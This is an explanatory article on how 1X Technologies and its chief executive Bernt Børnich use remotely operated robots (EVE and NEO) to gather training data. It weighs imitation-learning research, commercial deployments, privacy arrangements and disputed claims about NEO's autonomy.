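# Bernt Børnich on teleoperation as a data strategy, from EVE to NEO

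## Why did Børnich want people to operate robots in order to train them?

Bernt Øivind Børnich is a Norwegian roboticist and the chief executive of the humanoid robot company 1X Technologies. For years he argued that a general-purpose robot should learn from people who operate it remotely while it does real work. He holds a degree in robotics and nano-electronics from the University of Oslo, according to Robohub's *Bernt Øivind Børnich*. RAISE Summit's *Bernt Børnich* lists earlier work on business software, embedded systems and medical devices. He told the Moonshots Podcast (2025) that he decided to build humanoids at age 11, with Honda's walking robot Asimo as his model.

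The company started in Norway in 2014 as Halodi Robotics and took its present name in 2022. Børnich said it began in a barn, and an early investor later sold the farm to keep it going. Most accounts call him the founder, though Robohub's *Halodi Robotics’ EVEr3* (2019) describes him as a co-founder.

EVE, the company's first humanoid, rolls on wheels. Kaspersky's *Autonomous or VR-controlled, this robot adapts to humans* lists it as 1.86 metres tall and under 80 kilograms, with arms that can each lift 8 kilograms. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset can take control of EVE, which then copies their movements. Security and logistics firms later used it in their work.

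NEO walks on two legs and is meant for the home. The 2025 version weighed about 30 kilograms and had motors that pulled on tendons, much as muscles do. In TED's *Meet NEO, Your Robot Butler in Training* (2025), Børnich showed it vacuuming and watering plants. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) reported that NEO was due in American homes at the end of 2026 and that operators would control it at first.

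### How a robot learns from an operator

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. At 1X, the operator usually sees through the robot's cameras with a headset and moves its arms with hand controllers. A computer records the camera images along with the movements the operator commands at each moment. A recording of one task is called a demonstration.

The aim is to produce a policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into movements. In imitation learning, engineers adjust a neural network until, given the images from the demonstrations, it produces roughly the movements the operator made. They don't write rules for actions such as gripping a door handle. If the training works, the robot does the task autonomously, with no person controlling its movements.

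### The missing data

Chatbots learn from text that people have already put online, but robots have no comparable stock of movements to learn from. Bram Vanderborght, a roboticist in Brussels, made the same point in an interview with his university, VUB, saying that the internet is full of text, while robot control needs even more sensor data and often lacks it.

Børnich argued that video leaves out part of what happens when a person acts. Someone who reaches for a cup has a goal, expects a certain result, acts, and then sees what happened. A YouTube clip of the same reach contains only the camera's images. It does not include the commands that moved the hand, and viewers can only guess the goal. A teleoperated recording includes the commands, and usually the goal as well, because somebody chose the task.

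He also estimated, using what he called napkin math, that 10,000 robots recording for most of the day would gather more than all the useful, non-duplicated video that people upload to YouTube daily. At twelve hours each, the robots would record 120,000 hours a day. Whether his claim holds depends on how much of YouTube's video counts as useful, and he gave no figure for that.

Even if he is right, the robot needs recordings with movements attached, which don't have to come from teleoperation. *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023) describes a cheaper way to collect them, using a hand-held tool built from inexpensive parts and an iPhone. Researchers used it to gather 13 hours of data in 22 New York homes, and their system could then learn a new task from five minutes of demonstrations. With teleoperation, however, the recording comes from the same body and cameras that will later do the job, and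 the robot can get some work done in the meantime. Vanderborght raised a more basic doubt. He pointed out that children learn from very little, which suggests that the need for so much data comes from present methods and may not last.

### The operator as existence proof

Before 1X teaches a robot a new task, someone puts on the headset and tries to do the task through the robot. *Data Collection for Embodied Learning and Smart Behavior*, an unsigned 1X post from 2023, gives the reason. If a person can do the task while seeing only through the robot's cameras and moving only its limbs, then "there exists at least one neural network (the human brain)" that can do it with those inputs.

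Børnich was still using the idea in 2025, partly to settle disputes at 1X. When software engineers blame the robot's hands and hardware engineers blame the neural network, the company calls in its best operator. If the operator can do the task, the hardware is good enough. He also said that "the right neural net can do it with enough data."

The argument holds for the hardware, because an operator's success rules out a gripper that is too weak or a camera that cannot see the handle. The conclusion about the network does not follow. The operator has decades of practice with doors and cups and remembers what happened a minute ago, while the network that has to copy the operator must be small enough to run quickly on the robot's own computer. The missing assumption is what Foster, Block and Misra (2024) call realizability in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, which means that the set of policies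 training can choose from contains the expert's policy. An operator's success does not establish this, because it shows only that some system can do the task.

Even if the right settings for a robot's model exist, training still has to find them, and demonstrations alone may not be enough. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies unstable systems, in which a small disturbance grows instead of dying away, as when someone balances a broom on a palm. It proves that in the worst case, no method that learns only from an expert's demonstrations can avoid errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This does not mean that a robot cannot learn to open a door. It does mean that when an operator can do a task through the robot, recordings of the operator will not necessarily teach the robot to do it, however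 many there are.

The test is also unreliable when the operator fails, because the headset may be the bottleneck. By August 2025, Børnich said, NEO's hands could sense more, and faster, than 1X could pass on to an operator. The robot was learning to handle objects by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score for success) and could do things "that the operator could just dream of." The method is a sensible quick check on hardware and sensors, but it doesn't prove that a trainable network exists. Børnich conceded that success on single tasks did not yet generalize across tasks.

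### Two seconds at the door

1X also used the headset to get a sense of how hard a task would be to learn. For example, the company wrote that, other things being equal, a demonstration that opens a door in 2 seconds is much easier to learn from than one that takes 20.

A made-up calculation shows why this might be so. Say that the policy chooses 10 actions a second, that each is right 99% of the time, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the attempt. The quick door then takes 20 correct predictions in a row and the slow one takes 200:

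0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, and 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The robot gets through the door 82% of the time in one case and 13% in the other. These numbers are illustrative, not 1X's, and a real robot that fumbles a handle can often try again. Many policies also predict actions in chunks, several at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that chunks help mainly because their later actions are based on an earlier observation, made when the robot had strayed less, rather than because there are fewer predictions to get wrong.

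1X worked hard to make the interface fast and intuitive because an operator's hesitation ends up in the training data as noise. It also drew a general ranking from the experience: "data quality > data quantity > algorithms."

The evidence for that ranking is mixed. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a simulated assembly task, using 300 successful demonstrations by six people of varying skill. Policies trained on the shortest half succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a random half, so 1X was right that short demonstrations tend to be good ones. But policies trained on the full set, including the slow recordings, succeeded 79.7% of the time. With only the shortest quarter, success dropped to 63.0%, almost the same as with a random quarter. The gap between the best half and the full set is within the noise, but no way of picking demonstrations reliably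 beat using all of them.

Bad demonstrations are a separate problem from slow ones. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates how much each recorded movement influences the trained policy and uses this to filter out failed attempts, among other things. On a real robot, this method beat simpler filters by up to 30%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that intuitive measures of quality sometimes gave worse results than choosing at random.

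Putting algorithms last looks like the weakest part of the ranking. Simchowitz and colleagues compared several kinds of policy on a simulated system designed to be difficult. Plain imitation drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, drifted less, and one that carried out 4 or 8 actions at a time did better still.

### Why errors snowball

The door calculation treated every slip as independent, which is optimistic in one respect, because one slip usually makes the next more likely. An operator who opens doors well never shows the robot what to do when its hand has missed the handle and the door is half shut. After a small error, the policy receives an image unlike anything in its training data, and its next action is likely to take the robot even further from the situations it was trained on.

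*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies this problem. If a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε errors over a task of T steps, rather than the roughly Tε one might expect. Opening a door that takes ten times as many steps can therefore lead to a hundred times as many errors.

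Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner act and has the expert supply the right action for each situation the learner reaches. Those answers join the training data, and the cycle repeats. If the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, errors grow roughly in proportion to T.

In Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which karts can fall off a floating track, more laps of good human driving did not help the imitator, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. Training on corrections for states that the imitator itself had reached stopped the falls after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the imitator kept getting stuck against obstacles because its expert always jumped well before reaching them. That expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, which the imitator lacked. 1X's rule that the operator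 should see only what the robot sees avoids this mismatch in information.

On-policy data is data recorded while the robot's own policy is in control, and 1X wanted its corrections to come from this data. In its 2023 post, 1X advised collecting new examples where the model fails and retraining on them without changing the algorithm. This step has the firmest support of any in the argument.

This is disputed, though. Foster and colleagues showed that under certain assumptions, including realizability, plain imitation need not get worse as tasks get longer, and in their experiment with a simulated walking figure it did not. Simchowitz and colleagues answer that the guarantee requires matching the expert's actions exactly, which is feasible for chess moves but not for the continuous motion of a joint. They also found that imitation can work without corrections if the demonstrations cover enough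 different situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) similarly finds that deliberate exploration during recording keeps errors from exploding. These findings are in tension with 1X's preference for short, clean demonstrations, which contain fewer awkward situations and so make the company more dependent on corrections to supply them.

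### The data flywheel

These steps form a loop that robot companies call a data flywheel. The company deploys robots that can do part of a job, and when a policy gets stuck, an operator takes over, which is called an intervention. Børnich had described this arrangement for EVE years earlier, as a robot that patrolled by itself until its owner put on the headset. Labelling takes little work because the system has stored the operator's commands with the camera images, though someone still has to remove bad recordings. Engineers retrain the policy on the larger collection and send it back to the robots, which should then fail less often, or at least in different situations. Operators intervene in the remaining failures, and the loop repeats.

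1X handed much of this work to the operators. Its AI team trained a base model with a general visual understanding of the world. The operators designed tasks, recorded demonstrations, trained and deployed the resulting models, and collected more data where those models performed poorly. The company reasoned that people who have trained a model know better which recordings are worth making. In its job advertisement *Android Operator (Moss, Norway)*, 1X asked for dexterity and experience with virtual reality, and the interviews included a 90-minute session with a test drive of the robot.

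Børnich thought teleoperation's bad reputation was undeserved. "It is just labeled data," he said on the Moonshots Podcast, comparing it to the questions and answers that people write by hand to fine-tune chatbots.

Børnich wanted operators to train robots among people, rather than in a warehouse full of mock kitchens, because he thought most work is social. If robots are to be careful around a pet or hold a door for an elderly person, he told NVIDIA's AI Podcast, "they have to live and learn among us." Elsewhere he gave the example of an empty coffee cup, which may need washing or refilling, or may belong to someone who keeps the same cup all day. His argument is plausible, but he did not compare robots trained among people with robots trained in mock-ups. It explains why 1X wanted its robots at customers' sites, and later in homes, before they could work autonomously.

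Every intervention in the loop takes up a person's time. TBPN Digest's *1X Technologies CEO on deploying 100 NEO humanoid robots into homes* (2025), a summary of a June 2025 interview, describes teleoperation as a bootstrapping tool that is too labour-intensive to sustain at volume. Two months later, Børnich said that 1X's operators were giving broader commands, such as where to put the hands and what to grasp, while the network worked out the rest. As the network learned more, he expected to reach a point "where the operator goes away."

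## What did EVE's work in security and industry show?

EVE was the first robot 1X put to work for customers, mostly as a security guard. Guarding suits the loop of deployment, intervention and retraining because a patrol robot can do most of a shift by itself and a person can handle the rest remotely.

### A night on patrol

ADT Commercial, the American security company that became EVE's best-known customer, wanted the robot to work in big buildings with wide hallways, at first only after hours. According to 1X's *Meet EVE*, EVE maps the site before it starts work, and 1X trains the customer's staff. The robot then drives its route alone, opening doors and taking lifts, while its cameras send pictures to a control centre where an operator watches several robots.

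Most of what goes wrong is trivial. In Science Norway's *This robot will clean your home and do your laundry*, Børnich gave the example of a door alarm. The operator puts on the headset and sees through EVE's cameras that someone has left a shoe in the doorway, then controls EVE to bend down, remove the shoe and close the door. On other nights, the problem might be an open window or a coffee machine left on. Unlike a guard, who can walk only one round at a time, an operator can monitor a fleet of robots. Børnich did not say how many robots one person could handle, although the cost of the service depends on it.

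Two years before this 2024 arrangement, EVE did less by itself. The March 2022 announcement, RoboticsTomorrow's *Halodi Robotics Inks Contract with ADT Commercial*, describes a robot that performed "pre-programmed services", with an operator taking over to open doors and pick up objects. In January 2023, ADT (2023) still listed autonomous patrols, doors and lifts as functions in development, and warned in a footnote that it might drop some of them before launch. A reporter for TechInformed saw EVE that month on ADT's stand at CES, the Las Vegas electronics show. A mixture of virtual reality and AI controlled it, with an operator in the control centre.

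1X says it began using a learned, camera-based policy for patrol tasks in 2023. This change is important because a robot can patrol autonomously without learning, by following a stored map with hand-written code, so the earlier patrols provide little evidence about whether teleoperated data works. For the later patrols, the most useful figure would be how often an operator had to step in, but the companies' descriptions don't include it.

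### The order for 140 robots

ADT Commercial invested in the company, then called Halodi, in April 2021. In Security Systems News' *ADT Commercial introduces humanoid robotics to security industry*, ADT Commercial executive Dan Bresingham explained that the investment came with the exclusive right to sell the security robot once it worked. He expected at least three customer pilots in early 2022 and sales by the end of that year. *Slowly Bot Surely* (Bateman, 2022) reported pilots with three customers, each with two robots. A month later, ADT Commercial and Halodi announced a contract for 140 robots, which Børnich called the biggest ever for humanoids, to his company's knowledge.

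In January 2023, ADT said the robot was still in its piloting phase and delayed its target date for sales to late 2023. In March it was still looking for more pilot partners, according to Security Today's *ADT Commercial Announces Autonomous Drones Get First Pilot Sale* (2023). By May, EVE was patrolling two manufacturing sites, one in the United States and one in Europe (Keval, *Open AI-backed start-up deploys robot as security guard*, 2023). In August, ADT sold its commercial business for $1.6 billion (IPVM, *ADT Overview*). The business was renamed Everon.

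After that, 1X's and Everon's accounts differ. 1X wrote that fleets of EVEs were working at corporate campuses guarded by Everon, and in a separate post placed them both in Everon's own facilities and with its clients. Everon's *How Technology Can Alleviate Surveillance Blind Spots* describes the same robot as a "version in development" that will "eventually" be capable of patrols. Everon had invested in 1X and resold its robots, so it had good reason to advertise a finished product if one existed. Its caution suggests that EVE was being piloted at a few sites rather than used routinely, though both companies may have been describing the same robots.

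Børnich told Science Norway that 1X had built 75 EVEs and that about half were with customers. The interview dates from 2024, because the article gives 2025 as NEO's launch year and calls it next year. About two years after the contract, then, 1X had built little more than half as many EVEs as ADT had ordered. Even if Everon had all the robots that were with customers, it would have received only about a quarter of the order, and Børnich said that some were with aerospace and logistics customers. It is unclear what happened to the rest of the order.

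He also said, "We're no longer in the pilot stage." He had a point, because customers were paying for EVE when, he said, other companies' humanoids usually went to customers as research projects. But three dozen robots is a modest business. In *1X*, Segal (2025) reports that EVE cost about 1 million Norwegian kroner ($100,000) to build and that ADT leased each one for about half that a year. Segal puts EVE's leasing income from ADT in 2022 at roughly 70 million kroner. That matches the annual income from 140 robots at half a million each, but ADT was still running pilots at the end of 2022, so the figure looks like the value of the full contract rather than money received. On the same terms, the robots that customers had in 2024 would have earned less than 20 million kroner a year.

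Other makers of security robots struggled too. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, a 2026 investigation with Proof News, found at least 21 deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. Most of the cancellations involved Knightscope, whose robots have no arms. At San Antonio's airport, the Knightscope robot did not respond efficiently to door alarms. EVE had hands and a remote operator to handle such alarms, so these failures aren't direct evidence against it, but they do suggest that customers were losing patience with security robots. The trade publication IPVM, in a summary listed with its *The Failure of Security Robotics 1.0 Analyzed*, noted that robots and drones declined between 2023 and 2024 at ISC West, the trade show where ADT had presented EVE.

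### Shops, hospitals and warehouses

The best documented of the other trials was in grocery shops. StrongPoint (2021), a Norwegian supplier of shop technology, announced a partnership with Halodi worth about 8 million kroner, half for joint development and half as an investment in Halodi. The plan was to have a prototype by the end of 2021 and start mass production in 2023, according to AM's *Eesti poodidesse tulevad 2023. aastal tööle humanoidrobotid* (2021), an Estonian report. The robot's main job would be restocking shelves, which takes 30% of a grocery shop's labour hours by StrongPoint's estimate.

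It did not keep to that schedule. StrongPoint's *Reshelving Robot*, a page written after Halodi had become 1X, still describes the partners as "working to commercialize" the machine. In July 2023, StrongPoint strengthened a deal to distribute in-store robots from a Danish company, Coalescent Mobile Robotics (StrongPoint, 2023). StrongPoint was no longer relying on one supplier, though the deal doesn't prove it had given up on EVE.

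Segal names three more paying pilot customers: the Italian packaging firm Altopack, Sunnaas Hospital in Norway and the Belgian care organisation i-mens. He gives no results for any of them.

Børnich's statements about logistics don't quite agree. In 2025 he told the Moonshots Podcast that 1X had deployed EVE in guarding and logistics in 2022 and 2023, but in 2024 he had described warehouse work as still in testing and "not far from commercial deliveries." The logistics deployments were therefore probably trials. Børnich said the work was still in testing because the robot had to compete with people who do the same thing for eight hours a day and are quick at it. He expected car manufacturing to be harder still, because a robot cannot fail there, and thought 1X might enter that market in two to three years.

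### The 2024 video

In early 2024, 1X released a video of a group of EVEs doing warehouse and factory tasks. The company said the video contained no teleoperation, cuts, speed-ups or scripted movements. A single learned policy controlled the wheels, arms, grippers, torso and head, sending commands ten times a second.

1X trained a base model on demonstrations from 30 EVEs. It then fine-tuned that model for a family of tasks, such as opening doors, and fine-tuned the result for a single task, such as opening one specific door. The company said its operators could add a new skill with a few minutes of data collection and training on a desktop graphics processor.

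If 1X's description is accurate, the video shows that policies trained on teleoperated demonstrations could run real robots with nobody at the controls. It is better evidence than a typical robot video because it has no cuts. If ten robots appeared in one continuous shot and each succeeded half the time, all ten would succeed in only about one take in a thousand. A company that got such a shot therefore probably had fairly reliable robots. Separate clips are much easier to get, since a robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one clean take in ten tries.

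Viewers still have to trust 1X that nobody was teleoperating the robots in the video. The video also gives no success rate and shows no test in a building where the robots had never trained. Fine-tuning on one particular door suggests that 1X did not yet expect the general door model to be good enough. Børnich made a similar point that year when he told Science Norway that nobody in robotics had yet got robots to do tasks they had never seen or trained for, although 1X was beginning to get this to work. Needing only a few minutes per skill is practical for a customer with one building and a fixed list of jobs, but it is less impressive for a general-purpose robot, because a person still has to record data for every new skill.

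### Why Børnich turned to homes

When 1X unveiled the NEO Beta prototype in August 2024, it was returning to an old plan to build robots for the home, though *1X unveils NEO Beta as it prepares to deploy humanoids* (Oitzman, 2024) described the prototype as a move from commercial settings to consumers. Bresingham said that Halodi had first meant its robots to help elderly people at home, and that security was much further down its list until ADT became involved. Eric Jang, a former Google researcher who joined in 2022, recalls in *Leaving 1X* (2026) that sceptics were already asking why the company was targeting homes rather than factories. At the time it had only about 40 people in Norway and 2 in Texas.

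Børnich's case for homes is partly commercial. He argues that humanoids only make sense in very large numbers, because a specialised machine is always better at any single job, and that consumer products such as the iPhone reach those numbers fastest. He also expected early home buyers to be technology enthusiasts who would accept a product that took time to mature, which may make them more forgiving than a car factory.

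TBPN Digest summarises Børnich as saying in June 2025 that a factory yields roughly 20 to 30 hours of useful data before learning levels off. Two months later, on the Moonshots Podcast, he said that EVE stopped learning after about 20 to 40 hours on a specific task. He put moving a cup back and forth all day at the low end, and guarding, which involves different doors, at 40 hours or more. He had already said in 2024 that a robot has little left to learn after packing a box of shoes 200 times.

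It is plausible that repetition stops helping. Imitation learning experiments have found that recordings from new places, with new objects, better prepare a policy for unfamiliar situations than extra recordings from the same place. But Børnich gave no learning curves or success rates, and the changing figures sound like a rule of thumb.

It is also unclear which hours he was counting. If he meant hours of operation, a robot that patrols eight hours a night would reach 40 hours in five nights. If he meant recordings of operators at work, and an operator steps in five times a night for two minutes each time, reaching 40 hours would take 240 nights. A customer's building would be nearly useless as a source of data after a week in the first case, but would stay useful for most of a year in the second.

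The success rate at which the robot levels off matters just as much. At 99.9%, it has more or less learned the job and can start earning money. If it levels off at 90%, it has stalled, and the cause might be the policy, the demonstrations or the gripper rather than the site. EVE's slow progress in logistics makes this a real possibility.

Industrial sites have some advantages for a robot that has stalled. If it drops one object in a thousand and handles a thousand a day in a warehouse, engineers will see the failure about once a day and can collect corrections for it. In a home where it picks up 20 similar objects a day, they will see it about once every 50 days. Results are also easier to measure in a warehouse, which can count boxes per hour and compare the robot with the person who did the job before. In a home, the laundry is different every day, and people disagree about what counts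 as tidy.

The levelling-off also applies to a single task, while the conclusion is about a type of workplace. A factory contains many tasks, and layouts differ between warehouses. EVE seems to have worked at only a few sites, so it may have run out of variety for that reason alone. Børnich's account is a good argument for moving robots between many places and jobs, but a weaker one for homes in particular. In 2024 he counted it as an advantage that 1X's robots would work in homes, factories and warehouses.

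Børnich had no comparable figure for homes, which offer a lot of variety in one place. Asked on the podcast how many hours a robot could keep learning in a home, he said, "We don't know yet," and added that 1X saw no cap at its current scale. Two months earlier, the company had been testing NEO in employees' homes and was still preparing its first deliveries to customers.

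## How does NEO gather data in homes, and is it autonomous?

1X opened pre-orders for NEO on 28 October 2025. Buyers could pay $20,000 for priority delivery in 2026, or subscribe for $499 a month and wait longer, according to *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). Fortune (2026) reported that subscribers had to commit to six months, so trying NEO would cost about $3,000. The fees would reach the purchase price after about 40 months. Deliveries would start mainly in the United States, with other countries to follow from 2027.

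NEO does some tasks by itself, and a 1X employee does others by operating it remotely, which 1X calls Expert Mode. Expert Mode brings Børnich's data strategy into private homes, because each session can produce demonstrations in a kitchen or bedroom that 1X has never seen.

### An Expert Mode session

An owner who wants NEO to do the laundry, 1X's own example of a job for an expert, adds it to the robot's list of chores and books a time. The owner has to approve when the operator connects, and AI News reported that this applies to every session. A 1X employee in the United States then puts on a headset, sees the room through NEO's cameras and moves the robot's body to do the job. The headset is a Quest 3, a consumer model, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Lights in the rings on NEO's ears change colour while the operator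 is connected, and the owner can end the session at any time. Afterwards, 1X can use this demonstration of the chore to train NEO's policy.

EVE's operators took over when the robot got stuck, so their recordings began where it needed help. An Expert Mode session begins with a chore that NEO doesn't know. If the operator does all of it, the recording is a demonstration with few of the corrections that keep a policy's errors from compounding. 1X may intend to collect both demonstrations and corrections. It writes on its order page that an expert can "remotely supervise" NEO's actions, and if the robot tries the chore first while the expert watches, the session would yield corrections too.

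Scheduled sessions would also produce far less data than the 120,000 hours a day implied by Børnich's napkin math. If 10,000 owners each book one hour a week, the total is about 1,400 hours a day, a little over 1% of his figure. NEO could work much longer each day, since 1X says its battery lasts four hours and regains an hour of running time in six minutes. The limit is how often people want a stranger looking around their home. To get near Børnich's figure, 1X would also need recordings of NEO working by itself, and owners who agree to share them.

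### What owners agree to

"If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," Børnich told Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal, as DroneXL (2025) reported. DroneXL added that anyone taking delivery in 2026 must accept that operators will control the robot and see inside the home. According to *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*, a Particle.news summary of press coverage, 1X calls this arrangement a privacy "social contract". Early owners let the company learn from teleoperated sessions in their homes, and in return NEO should become autonomous sooner.

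AI News, however, reported that NEO works locally by default and stores no personal data, and that owners can opt out of sharing entirely. This seems to conflict with Børnich's remark and with 1X's product page, which advertises a memory that retains information to personalise NEO's answers. According to Segal, the 2025 software used a language model outside the robot to interpret spoken commands, so not everything stayed on board then either. One guess that would reconcile these accounts is that owners can withhold what NEO records when it works alone, but not the recordings of Expert Mode sessions.

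The documents that customers accepted when they pre-ordered NEO don't explain how 1X handles recordings made in their homes. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers cookies, payment details and job applications, but not NEO's cameras or session recordings. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the $200 deposit buys a place on a waiting list, and customers see the terms of sale only when 1X invites them to buy. Those terms may set out how long 1X keeps a recording, who can watch it and whether the owner can have it deleted, but people who put down a deposit at the launch could not know. They weren't risking much, because the order page called the deposit "fully refundable" and the *Pre-Order Terms* allow a refund until 14 days after the invitation.

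1X also promised zones in the home that NEO will never enter and the ability to blur people's faces, according to The Robot Report. These measures are sensible but have obvious gaps. Blurring faces doesn't hide a prescription left on the counter, and a robot that stays out of the bedroom can still see through an open door. The owner's approval doesn't cover guests, who may not know what a change of colour in NEO's ears means. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports that only 20 US states have data privacy laws, so Americans can't always rely on the law either.

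Blurring may be a drawback for 1X too, since Børnich wanted robots to learn among people. If the training data is also blurred, NEO will learn little from people's facial expressions.

### Has anyone received one?

1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that customers reserved 10,000 NEOs, a full year's production, in five days. At $200 each, the reservations brought in about $2 million, compared with $200 million if every customer buys a robot outright, so they show more interest than commitment to buy.

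Six months later, in the same post, Børnich answered customers' most common question, "Where is my NEO?" He said some would get theirs in 2026 and others later. Robots from the new factory in Hayward, California, were going first to 1X staff, who were testing them at home. The factory had made 17,000 motors by then. NEO has 75 degrees of freedom (separate ways its joints can move), 44 of them in the hands. If each degree of freedom needs one motor, 17,000 would be enough for about 230 robots, or about 550 if the hands use a different motor. In either case, 1X had far fewer than 10,000 robots to ship.

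Accounts of what has happened since do not agree. Segal's profile of 1X says that the company "has started initial consumer deployments", which would mean that customers have robots. But the profile was updated in September 2025, a month before pre-orders opened, so it can't refer to people who ordered NEO at the launch. It may mean the early testers who, Segal says, received the NEO Beta prototype. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian magazine article from October, says in its headline that humanoids have finally arrived in people's flats, but its summary says only that NEO is on sale and that an operator in a headset runs it.

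Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November and repeated Børnich's promise to get it into homes before the end of the year. Koetsier also reported that some employees already had a NEO head without a body. 1X's chief designer had shown one of these heads, rejected for a factory defect, choosing a film on a television on request. Koetsier's account is the latest of the three and the most specific about timing, so customer deliveries had probably not begun by early November. It is unclear whether any customer had received a NEO by early December.

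Segal records a much faster plan, with thousands of NEOs in 2025 and tens of thousands in 2026. The delay resembles what happened with EVE's order for ADT. It matters for the data strategy because NEO's home data has so far come mainly from the homes of people who work for 1X. Many of these homes are probably near the same few offices, and their owners know the robot and have good reason to be patient with it. Børnich left factories for the variety in strangers' homes, but NEO has collected little data there yet.

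### The Wall Street Journal's test

Stern spent a day with NEO before the launch, and an operator controlled everything she saw it do. Particle.news describes the performance as slow and error-prone. Stern compared the experience to a day with a toddler. In her video, which KnowTechie quotes, she warned that the next few years would be about "raising" a robot rather than owning a very useful one, and that owners would give up privacy to do it.

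DroneXL concluded that NEO couldn't perform a single task autonomously. One demonstration isn't enough to establish that, because 1X may have had abilities that it didn't use that day. Still, a company with a reliable autonomous chore would surely have shown it to a national newspaper ahead of its launch. Because a person was controlling NEO, its slowness must have come from the hands, the headset or the operator's skill rather than the policy. 1X had argued that slow demonstrations are harder to learn from.

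1X nevertheless writes on its product page that "NEO works autonomously by default." This sentence prompted much of the criticism. *What We're Watching*, a comment on Stern's video in the trade magazine New Equipment Digest, says that NEO "blurs the line" between automation and human control.

1X has a good answer to any charge of secrecy. In the next sentence on the page, it explains that owners can schedule an expert for chores NEO doesn't know, so a careful reader will know that people are involved. Børnich also spoke openly to Stern about operators seeing into people's homes.

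The wording is still vague about how much NEO does on its own. "By default" describes what happens when nobody has booked an expert, and it would be accurate even if the robot only opened the front door and did nothing else all day. "Supervise" suggests someone watching a robot work, but the operator in Stern's test was doing the work. 1X's own examples also conflict. The launch announcement includes folding laundry among the jobs NEO does at the click of a button, while the order page gives laundry as its example for Expert Mode. 1X also promises in the announcement that NEO will fetch items from the first day, yet Road to VR lists fetching a bottle of water from the fridge among the things it still had to learn.

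Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube, objected that buyers would be paying for a promise. iFixit's NEO page lists his video, "The Problem with this Humanoid Robot". According to TBPN Digest (2025), the hosts of the technology talk show TBPN disagreed and treated teleoperation as part of the business.

The pre-order terms support Brownlee. They describe all product information on 1X's site as a "general illustration" that carries no warranty, which would include the statement that NEO "is built for full autonomy". The terms of sale may add a warranty. In 1X's favour, customers pay the full price only after they are invited to buy, and by then they may be able to see how NEO performs in other people's homes. The first buyers won't have that chance, and they will have to pay the $20,000 purchase price because subscriptions ship later.

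### Three questions in one word

Much of this dispute persists because people use "autonomous" to answer three different questions: who moved the robot in a given video, who does a given chore today, and how much of the robot's working time needs a person. An honest answer to one question can mislead someone asking another.

Viewers of a robot video need a label on every clip showing whether a policy, a script or an operator produced the movement, and preferably how many attempts it took. 1X has sometimes supplied the label, as it did with the 2024 EVE video. In July 2026 the company released a video of NEO's new hands, which have touch sensors and control how hard they grip. Press reports that month credited WIRED with finding that a script or an operator had produced some of the movements. If so, the video is still decent evidence that the hands can physically do things like pick up a coin,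 but it is weak evidence of what NEO can do alone. A script needs no operator, but it repeats fixed movements and may fail if someone moves the coin. Vargas (2026) similarly wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's impressive hardware still needed reliable autonomy before the robot could handle everyday chores.

To judge whether NEO or a remote operator does a chore today, a buyer would want NEO's success rate without intervention, measured in homes where it has not trained. According to 1X's launch announcement, NEO opens doors for guests, fetches items and turns off the lights at night from the first day. 1X gives no success rates for these tasks, and Notebookcheck pointed out that the company had not specified which functions would work fully autonomously at launch and which might need help. 1X has since made a broader claim in a January 2026 press release, AAP's *1X Unveils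 Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, which says that a new world model lets NEO turn any prompt into autonomous action. However, NEO could attempt an action without finishing the chore.

1X doesn't say on its product page, in its launch announcement or in its factory post how much of the time NEO spends on chores is under an operator's control. That share could be very different from the share of jobs that need an operator. For example, NEO might do 20 jobs in a day. It does 18 short ones by itself, such as answering the door, in 50 seconds each, and an operator does the other two in half an hour each. NEO has then done 90% of its jobs autonomously, but an operator has controlled it for 80% of its working time. 1X could fairly advertise the 90% figure, but the number of operators it has to hire depends on the 80% figure.

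Needing operators isn't necessarily a failure. A separate article in The Robot Report argues that 1X should embrace teleoperation and sell NEO as a way for people to work remotely, cleaning homes, hotels and care facilities from miles away. The article calls homes perhaps the worst possible place for an early-stage robot because they are messy and constantly changing, and a human operator handles mess far better than a policy does. Teleoperated cleaning would be a perfectly good service for a customer who simply wants a tidy kitchen, and 1X wouldn't have to claim that NEO is autonomous to sell it.

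The difficulty with remote cleaning is the price. A remote cleaner doesn't have to travel and can take jobs too short to be worth a visit, but Stern's test suggests that someone working through NEO gets less done in an hour than someone in the room. 1X's operators are also in the United States, so their wages are unlikely to be low. If an operator costs $25 an hour, an invented but modest figure, the $499 subscription pays for about 20 hours a month, or 40 minutes a day, with nothing left over for the robot. If 10,000 owners each wanted an hour a day, 1X would need 1,250 operators working eight-hour shifts every day.

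## Does teleoperated data lead to general-purpose autonomy?

Even if 1X could afford that many operators, each could record data from only one robot at a time. The number of operators therefore limits the supply of teleoperated data, however many robots the company builds.

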